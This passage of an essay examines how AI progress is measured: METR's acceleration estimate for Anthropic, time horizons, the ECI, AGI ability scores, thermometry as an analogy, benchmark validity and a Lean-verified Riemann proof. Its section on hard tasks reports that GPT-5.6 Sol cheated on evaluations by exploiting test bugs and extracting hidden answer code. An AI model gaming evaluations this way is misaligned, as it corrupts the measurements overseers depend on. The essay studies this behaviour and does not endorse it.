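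The two readings lead to different forecasts. A company that used to gain 15 points a year and then gains 28 should gain about 15 the next year if the extra 13 came from a single jump, but about 28 or more if its pace has changed. The unreleased models make the single-jump reading less plausible. Mowshowitz thinks they rule it out, but they cover only a few months.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but stressed that this figure was also very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by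 the same amount.

The writer Ramez Naam favors other causes. He notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding on training compute if the money went into staff, data or experiments. It is harder to reconcile with METR's 80%, although Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

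METR gave two reasons why its figure might be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Because the figure is a ratio, a slow baseline would raise it considerably. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20% higher than the baseline METR used, 1.9 would become about 1.6. However, progress could speed up further if AI takes over more of the research.

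Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that disclosing what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and help others go faster.

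As a result, readers can't tell from the published report whether a change of architecture contributed. If Anthropic had found a design with a better scaling exponent, that is the sort of information it would have removed.

### From human timings to a time horizon

METR's other scale uses human working time, a familiar unit, instead of the arbitrary points of an index. A team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan introduced this scale, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long skilled people typically take.

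The team first timed people with relevant expertise on software and research-engineering tasks, which ranged from a few seconds to many hours of work. It then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts a model's success from the logarithm of the human time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

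The horizon is *H*, the value of *t* at which the curve crosses 50%. The formula is the same as the ECI's, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Epoch infers each test's difficulty from AI models' results, while METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take people.

The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR found that the horizon at 80% success was roughly five times shorter than the horizon at 50%, which implies a β of about 0.6. A model with a four-hour horizon would then complete about 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. If the curve held at the extremes, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks that take people about 70 seconds. So a four-hour horizon does not mean a model can be trusted with four hours of work. The four hours are also the time people need for the task, and the model may finish it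 in minutes.

In the first paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction that March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

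Several critics doubt that the tasks represent real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry severe penalties for mistakes. METR had also found that models did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks.

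Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, which is a more serious problem for the trend. The January suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which took eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Errors in those estimates affect the newest models most, because long tasks hardly influence the horizons of weak models.

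For example, if the time horizon rises from 10 minutes to 10 hours in two years, it doubles about every 4.1 months. If the long tasks really take people half as long as estimated, the final horizon is 5 hours and the doubling time is 4.9 months. The trend is still steep, but part of the apparent acceleration would come from overestimating how long people take.

### Too few hard tasks, and a model that cheated

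METR needs a model to fail enough of the longest tasks, because otherwise almost any large value of *H* fits the data. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the 95% confidence interval for its 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that this left it unclear whether progress had sped up or the estimate was a statistical artifact. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that task suite.

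The problem became acute in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

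| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

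None of the treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating attempts as failures may penalize a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes rewards the model for skills the task was not supposed to test. Discarding them makes the horizon too long if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, because most of the discarded attempts would otherwise have been failures. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

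METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge the risk of one release, but it can't be used to check whether the trend has continued, because METR assumed that it had.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by publishing an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It covers public models and focuses on abilities that matter for AI research. Alongside the time horizon, Kinniment and colleagues model a composite index, the MCI. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds tasks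 estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check. According to figures from The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

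A rough check gives a similar pace. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew by a factor of 3.3 in the seven months between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, doubling about every four months. The agreement is loose because the two horizon estimates come from different sets of tasks and the first could be off several-fold.

ECI gains can be converted into time horizons, but the result doesn't independently confirm METR's trend. Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR had measured. At that rate, Epoch's 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and OpenAI's 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months. However, fitting the rule to models that appear on both scales already makes the two trends agree, and the rule could fail for models outside that range.

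Results were much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. MIT Technology Review suggested that this contrast arises because developers can easily apply reinforcement learning to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. They cannot easily apply it to a task such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

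A score of zero makes it hard to tell how far a model is from the required standard. If one in ten of a model's designs were useful, ten attempts would still produce no useful design about 35% of the time. A model just below the standard and one far below it could also both score zero.

Even so, the evaluation task matters more to superintelligence than its small place in the suite suggests. Designing tests of AI is part of designing better machines, the skill Good singles out in his argument. The definitions of superintelligence also cover nearly every field, including those where answers can't be checked automatically. Time horizons on checkable tasks could therefore keep doubling every few months and reach years without any system meeting those definitions.

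The time horizon also doesn't transfer directly to a company's own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, which suggests that their 50% time horizon on this work is closer to three hours than to forty.

### Averages over separate abilities

Another way to combine tests is to list abilities and measure each one. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means matching a well-educated adult.

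| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

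Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Examples include remembering a user's corrections over time and recalling a story after a delay. A design that permanently updated its own memory might improve this score where a larger transformer would not. But a harness that saves notes and retrieves them later could also raise it, so a high score alone wouldn't be evidence of a new architecture.

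A plain average lets a strength make up for a complete absence. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that a system without memory or reasoning should not look general because it is excellent at mathematics. He replaced the plain average with a family of averages. For *n* ability scores s_i,

M_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The formula gives the ordinary average at *p* = 1, the geometric mean at *p* = 0 and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. A system that scores 50 on each of two abilities gets 50 for every value of *p*. One that scores 90 and 10 gets 50 at *p* = 1, 30 at *p* = 0 and 18 at *p* = −1.

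Fourati averaged the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing a single one. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 24%. (He gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, but the published scores add up to 57%.) If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30% of the human standard, its ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from about 16% to about 55%.

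That jump exposes a weakness in the method. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so GPT-5's true value at p = 0 is 0%, not 16%. Fourati got 16% by replacing zeros with one millionth. If he had used one billionth, the result would have been half as large. His combined score of 24% depends less on this constant, but it still partly reflects a choice unrelated to the model.

Fourati's outside evidence for the measure is also weak. He noted that 24% was closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from about 10% to 18%. But a percentage on a puzzle test can't be compared directly with a percentage of human abilities, and the best ARC-AGI-2 scores passed 90% less than a year later. The definition of generality is a better argument for a strict average than this numerical match.

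The choice of average changes the size of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 but not the ranking, because GPT-5 is at least as good on all ten abilities and better on seven. GPT-5 therefore dominates GPT-4 in the sense Lawrence used in his review of the idea of superintelligence, and no set of positive weights could reverse the order. This is the most convincing result a battery of tests can give, since it does not depend on which abilities someone thinks matter most.

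The cognitive framework that Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2026 preserves that information by reporting a profile instead of a total. The profile shows whether one system is ahead on every faculty. If each system is ahead on some, none is ahead overall until somebody weights the faculties. However, much of a profile would be uncertain or blank because existing tests have gaps.

Hendrycks and colleagues' score also can't measure how far a system exceeds people, because it stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so the later models that produced new results on open problems could not score any higher there. The battery can still identify what a system lacks.

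### Where other architectures stand on these scales

As far as anyone outside the companies knows, transformers hold all the leading positions on these scales. The developers of the frontier models in Epoch's series don't publish full designs, but none of those models is publicly known to be anything other than a transformer. METR's time-horizon series also seems to contain no model known to use a different architecture. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the "T" in both names stands for "transformer". The DeepMind framework proposes a way to test systems of any design, but it has not provided a comparison of architectures either.

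The absence of other designs is weak evidence against them, because developers have spent far more compute and effort on transformers. A small recurrent model would do badly on all these scales because of its size, as would a small transformer.

Small specialized systems create the opposite problem. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 32% on a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. From that result alone, Epoch's formula would give it the same ability as a chatbot with the same score, although the chatbot can also write code and answer questions about history. AlphaZero could not take most of the tests. The ECI assumes that one number is enough to predict a system's results on every benchmark. This assumption works reasonably well for chatbots with similar training, whose strengths tend to go together, but it is most likely to fail for a new architecture with an unusual mix of strengths.

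Researchers would learn more about architecture from these scales if they used them on roughly matched pairs, such as Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3. They could run both models on all the benchmarks in the ECI and report the difference in their scores, then repeat this at several model sizes to see whether the gap grows.

The time horizon is probably too imprecise to compare architectures. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end, a difference of nearly four doublings, while the best controlled studies of new designs have mostly found smaller gains than doubling the compute would give. METR would need many more long tasks with measured human times to detect a difference that small.

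## How to check a trend when no measure is agreed

The Epoch index and METR's time horizon both show rapid progress, but no accepted standard exists to check either against. To validate a measure of intelligence, researchers need to know which systems are more intelligent, which itself requires a valid measure. Physicists once had the same problem with temperature and got around it by comparing thermometers with one another. AI researchers can borrow part of that method.

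### How physicists chose a thermometer

The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the history in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, give readings for thermometers that use three different liquids. All three read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but their readings differ in between.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
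| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Finding out which liquid expands evenly would require comparing each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, which only a trustworthy thermometer could measure.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tested thermometer liquids by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. On his scale water boiled at 80 degrees, so he calculated that an equal mixture of boiling and freezing water should be at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water always needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were warmer than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

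Victor Regnault avoided these theories in the 1840s by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, which he called comparability. Mercury failed the test: when an air thermometer read 350 °C, two mercury thermometers made with different glass read 354.0 and 360.5. Air passed, because two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C.

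Comparability can rule out an instrument but can't prove that one is right, because several types of thermometer might have passed and still disagreed with one another. Regnault found that a thermometer containing a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at 320 °C. He also used a mercury thermometer to make a small correction to his air thermometer, which was acceptable because an error in the correction barely affected the result. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarizes it, researchers start from an imperfect position and use their results to correct it.

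### How far the analogy holds

The method also works outside physics. In *Sensory Measurements*, Chang and Barwich (2015) apply it to tests of people's sense of smell. AI researchers have a reasonable starting point too, because some comparisons are clear on any sensible measure. For example, GPT-5 was at least as good as GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored.

AI researchers also have an advantage over De Luc. *Pluralizing measurement*, a study of how scientists determined the shape of the earth, argues that the severity of such circles depends on how well scientists can predict and control what they study. AI researchers have a great deal of control because they can train two networks that differ only in architecture.

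The analogy with temperature is weaker in other ways. If two thermometers disagree about an object, at least one is wrong, because the object has only one temperature, but two intelligence tests may disagree because they measure different abilities. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that the meaning of temperature can be standardized but the meaning of quality of life cannot, and intelligence is probably more like quality of life. Developers also change their models to get higher scores, whereas building a thermometer does not change how water expands.

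Tests of superhuman ability are also hard to check because there are no human scores to compare them with. The potter Josiah Wedgwood faced a similar problem when he measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, but according to the NYU notes, each of those was as poorly established as his, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

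### Defining intelligence mathematically

Another way to avoid the circle would be to define intelligence mathematically and rank systems by the definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summing over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and an environment is any computable situation that gives rewards for actions. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, which is at most 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit of length halves the environment's weight.

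Suppose a simple game takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 30. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simple game and nothing at chess scores 0.5 × 2^(−10). An agent that plays perfect chess and earns nothing in the simple game scores 2^(−30), about 524,000 times less. For this reason, Legg and Hutter give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because it covers infinitely many environments and, like Chollet's formula, depends on shortest programs. No general method can find these programs, because some candidates never stop running and no general test can identify all of those. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward.

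The weighting is also questionable. It relies on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments that can be described in at most 100 bits determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex. Doing science surely takes more than 100 bits to describe, so the measure would barely register an ability central to superintelligence.

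A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language or, in theoretical terms, the reference machine. Switching machines changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of only 100 bits can alter an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any rule of behavior a computer can follow, even doing nothing, one can choose a reference machine that puts it arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Such a machine has a very short program for a world that rewards only that behavior. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

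Recent tests use a fixed reference machine, so their results depend on which machine was chosen. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) used a tiny machine with five instructions. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 symbols, then calculated the best possible predictions from a few examples of a program's output. Language models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But in 45 of the 46 setups that revealed the models' probabilities, these were further from the ideal than random keystrokes would be.

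Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the ideal. Either they are no better at this kind of inference, or the tiny machine is a poor standard for judging them. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the researchers did not tell the models what kind of machine had produced the examples.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a small language model as the reference machine instead. The questions are sequences to continue, such as the countries around the Mediterranean in clockwise order. A question's difficulty is the number of bits in the shortest hint that lets the small model continue the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model writes. Researchers can therefore estimate a question's difficulty before any leading model has tried it.

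The choice of reference model can change the ranking. With Alibaba's Qwen3-14B as the reference, the fitted curves put Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 87 bits of ability and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at about 77. With Microsoft's Phi-4, they put Haiku at 78 and Flash-Lite at 98. Part of the reversal may come from the two reference models having approved different sets of questions.

### Construct validity

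Psychologists have long worked with properties they can't observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that when no outside standard exists, researchers should assess it by testing a network of predictions about the property. A test of anxiety, for instance, should give higher scores before an exam and should agree with other signs of anxiety. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong.

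*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well language-model benchmarks meet this standard. The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper.

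The choice of questions also affects what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

### Contamination, saturation and practice

A good test can become invalid after it is published. Training text from the internet may contain the questions, and *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes that when developers keep their data secret, nobody outside can tell whether a model learned a rule or memorized the answers. Suppose a model would have scored 50%, but 20% of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. It now scores 60%. When only newer models have trained on the leaked questions, progress looks faster than it is.

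Saturation makes progress look slower, so the two effects can partly cancel and leave a trend that looks perfectly normal.

As with the ARC-AGI puzzles, practice on similar questions also makes a high score weaker evidence of general ability. To check for leaks and narrow practice, researchers can write new questions of equal difficulty after training and see whether scores drop. Training two architectures on the same text removes much of the problem when comparing them, but it may not remove all of it, because an architecture with more parameters might memorize leaked answers better.

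### Agreement between independent measures

Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and tests of different abilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, leaving 48.

Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other. Sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing the concept they were supposed to measure. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Its questions often require noticing that a passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model can fail through poor reasoning without being biased.

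Benchmarks with the same format can agree and all be wrong, just as two mercury thermometers made with the same glass can. So agreement among the tests in an index such as the ECI is weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. Agreement between measures built in very different ways is more convincing. For example, Hernández-Orallo's measure of ability in bits had a correlation of 0.76 with the ECI, even though it doesn't use the tested models' scores to set the difficulty of tasks. But the comparison covered only ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

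### Predicting results that did not build the scale

A useful scale should also predict new results. Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the models' answers and predicted them from the rest. They did this once with a single ability score for a pair of benchmarks and once with a separate score for each. For knowledge and reasoning tests, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This supports using a single number for today's models, though the hidden answers came from the same models and benchmarks as the rest.

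In Hernández-Orallo's study, the difficulties calculated from Qwen3-14B had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the success of the twelve tested models. That is a good result, but the number of bits the visible part of the sequence takes gave −0.68 alone. Much of the correlation may therefore arise because long, unusual sequences are harder to continue.

Predicting useful work is a harder test. On METR's usual curve, a model with a 40-hour time horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. But OpenAI estimates that its agents complete fewer than half of its own research tasks of about that length. The tasks and systems differ, so this does not refute METR's measurements.

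### Measurement invariance

Comparing different kinds of system on one scale requires measurement invariance, which means that different kinds of system with equal ability have the same chance of success on each question. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers can't interpret a model's score on a human test as they would a person's unless they check this. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that questions on a personality test related to the underlying traits quite differently in language models than in people.

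The same check could work for architectures. Researchers would estimate each question's difficulty from the results of many transformers and keep those estimates fixed. They would then estimate a single ability score for a model with a different architecture and see whether its errors follow the same order of difficulty.

On a hypothetical test with 100 questions of each of five kinds, a transformer and a recurrent network both score 250 out of 500. The transformer's results match the expected pattern exactly.

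| Kind of question | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 88 | 88 |
| Finding an entry in a long list | 73 | 30 |
| Arithmetic | 50 | 50 |
| Writing code | 27 | 27 |
| Tracking many swaps | 12 | 55 |

The two networks have the same total score only because the recurrent network's advantage at tracking swaps cancels its weakness at finding entries. The transformer would be ahead if the test had twice as many list questions, and the recurrent network would be ahead if it had twice as many swap questions.

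No model fits such a pattern perfectly, so researchers should also hold back some transformers and measure how far their errors depart from the expected order. Only a clearly larger departure by the new architecture would count against using one scale. The models should also have the same training data, as Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 largely did, because different data can change which questions are hard for a model.

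*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) offers a template by comparing the order of question difficulties across versions of a benchmark in different languages. It avoids the classical method of matching groups by ability, because language affects how well models perform. Architecture can complicate matching in the same way. Published studies that apply such a test to transformers and other designs are hard to find.

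### Forecasts fixed in advance

If researchers choose the measure after the results are in, they can often find one that supports their theory. A forecast published beforehand prevents this if it specifies the tests, the scoring rules and the date. The scoring rules matter because METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts at cheating.

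The Epoch index passes a rough version of this check. Extrapolating from GPT-5's score gives about 166 for September 2026 at the rate Epoch had estimated by December 2025, and about 159 at the slower rate from before April 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. However, Epoch had not made this prediction in advance, and the result supports a trend in complete systems, not in architectures.

A forecast about an architecture is useful only if rival explanations predict different results. Chen and colleagues measured a gain of 1.55 times for their best variant at 10^20 FLOP. At 10^22 FLOP, the gain should be about 1.85 times if it keeps growing at the rate they found, or still 1.55 if it has stopped growing. With a scaling exponent near 0.1, these two predictions differ by less than 2% of the excess loss, so researchers would also have to state in advance how much the loss varies between repeated runs.

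### Why acceleration depends on the units

The same progress can look steady, explosive or nearly finished, depending on the scale. In this invented example, an index rises by 15 points a year, and the length of task a system can complete doubles with every five points. The fixed test has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1 in the ECI's formula.

| Year | Index | Task length at 50% success | Score on a fixed test |
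|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 minute | 5% |
| 1 | 115 | 8 minutes | 18% |
| 2 | 130 | 1.1 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 145 | 8.5 hours | 82% |
| 4 | 160 | 68 hours | 95% |

The index forms a straight line, the task length grows faster and faster, and the test score speeds up and then levels off. Anyone who knows one column can calculate the others, so the data alone can't show which curve represents the real pace. Thermometers have the same problem. If a mercury thermometer rises by 25 degrees every hour, a water thermometer next to it rises by 5, 21, 31 and then 43 degrees over the same four hours.

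Hernández-Orallo proposes bits as a well-founded unit of difficulty, with a true zero. A task that is ten bits harder takes an ideal search procedure about a thousand times more work. But the amount of search is as well defined as its logarithm, and steady progress in bits is exponential progress in the amount of search, so someone still has to decide which of the two measures matters.

Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale. Any scale that preserves order gives the same ranking. A compute-equivalent gain is also unaffected, because it compares the compute two designs need to reach the same score. A smooth change of scale preserves a sudden change in slope and the ratio of the slopes just before and just after it. But the reported accelerations of 7.1 times in OpenAI's loss and 1.9 times in Anthropic's index do depend on the scale, because they are ratios of average rates over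 long periods.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers debating sudden jumps in ability have already argued about units. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps could be an artifact of the scoring. Suppose three successive models are tested on ten-digit answers, every digit must be right, and errors on different digits are independent. If accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, accuracy on whole answers rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The first two models seem to lack the ability, so it appears to emerge suddenly in the third.

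Later work found that scoring does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored models on two multiple-choice benchmarks with smoother measures, including the probability each model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to rise only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where changing the measure did not remove the jump, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

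Both kinds of score are valid. A smooth score is better for forecasting because it can show improvement while whole answers are still nearly always wrong. An all-or-nothing score may better reflect practical use, since a program with one faulty line may not run.

Du and colleagues' result also suggests a test for new designs. If an ability appears in transformers at a certain loss, researchers could train a different architecture to the same loss on the same text and see whether the ability appears. It may not always appear, since pure Gated DeltaNet models had low loss but poor recall.

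## Superhuman mathematics beside ordinary work

A test with human scores becomes less useful once an AI system beats everyone who has taken it. Researchers can then turn to unsolved problems. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with an unreleased Claude model, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Several independent programs confirmed the proof. The same month, the best public AI agent failed about seven out of eight tasks in a new test of professional work. The proof is strong evidence of AI's progress in mathematics, but it doesn't tell us much about the architecture behind it.

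### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

In 2019 the mathematicians Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42:

(−80,538,738,812,075,974)³ + 80,435,758,145,817,515³ + 12,602,123,297,335,631³ = 42

The search took more than a million hours of computing time, but a laptop can check the answer in a fraction of a second.

Problems like this avoid most of the usual faults of a benchmark. The examiner can be less capable than the system. The answer can't have leaked into the training data, because nobody had it. The test doesn't need a human score either, since everyone who tried the problem before has failed.

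The example also shows that such tests can't establish whether a system solved a problem by insight. Booker and Sutherland's program succeeded by searching efficiently through an enormous number of possibilities, and few people would call it intelligent. One solved problem is also weak evidence of how often a system succeeds, especially if the developer doesn't report its failures.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a more conventional test of research-level mathematics, with known answers that a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected set of 43 as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared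 the tier saturated. The two scores aren't exactly comparable because the problems changed, but that change can't explain most of the increase. To measure further progress, researchers need harder problems, including ones without known answers.

### What the computer check established

The zeta function begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every zero of this function has real part 1/2, except the zeros at negative even integers. If he was right, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x · ln x. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives the estimate as about 78,627.

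On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel can check every step of an argument. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement.

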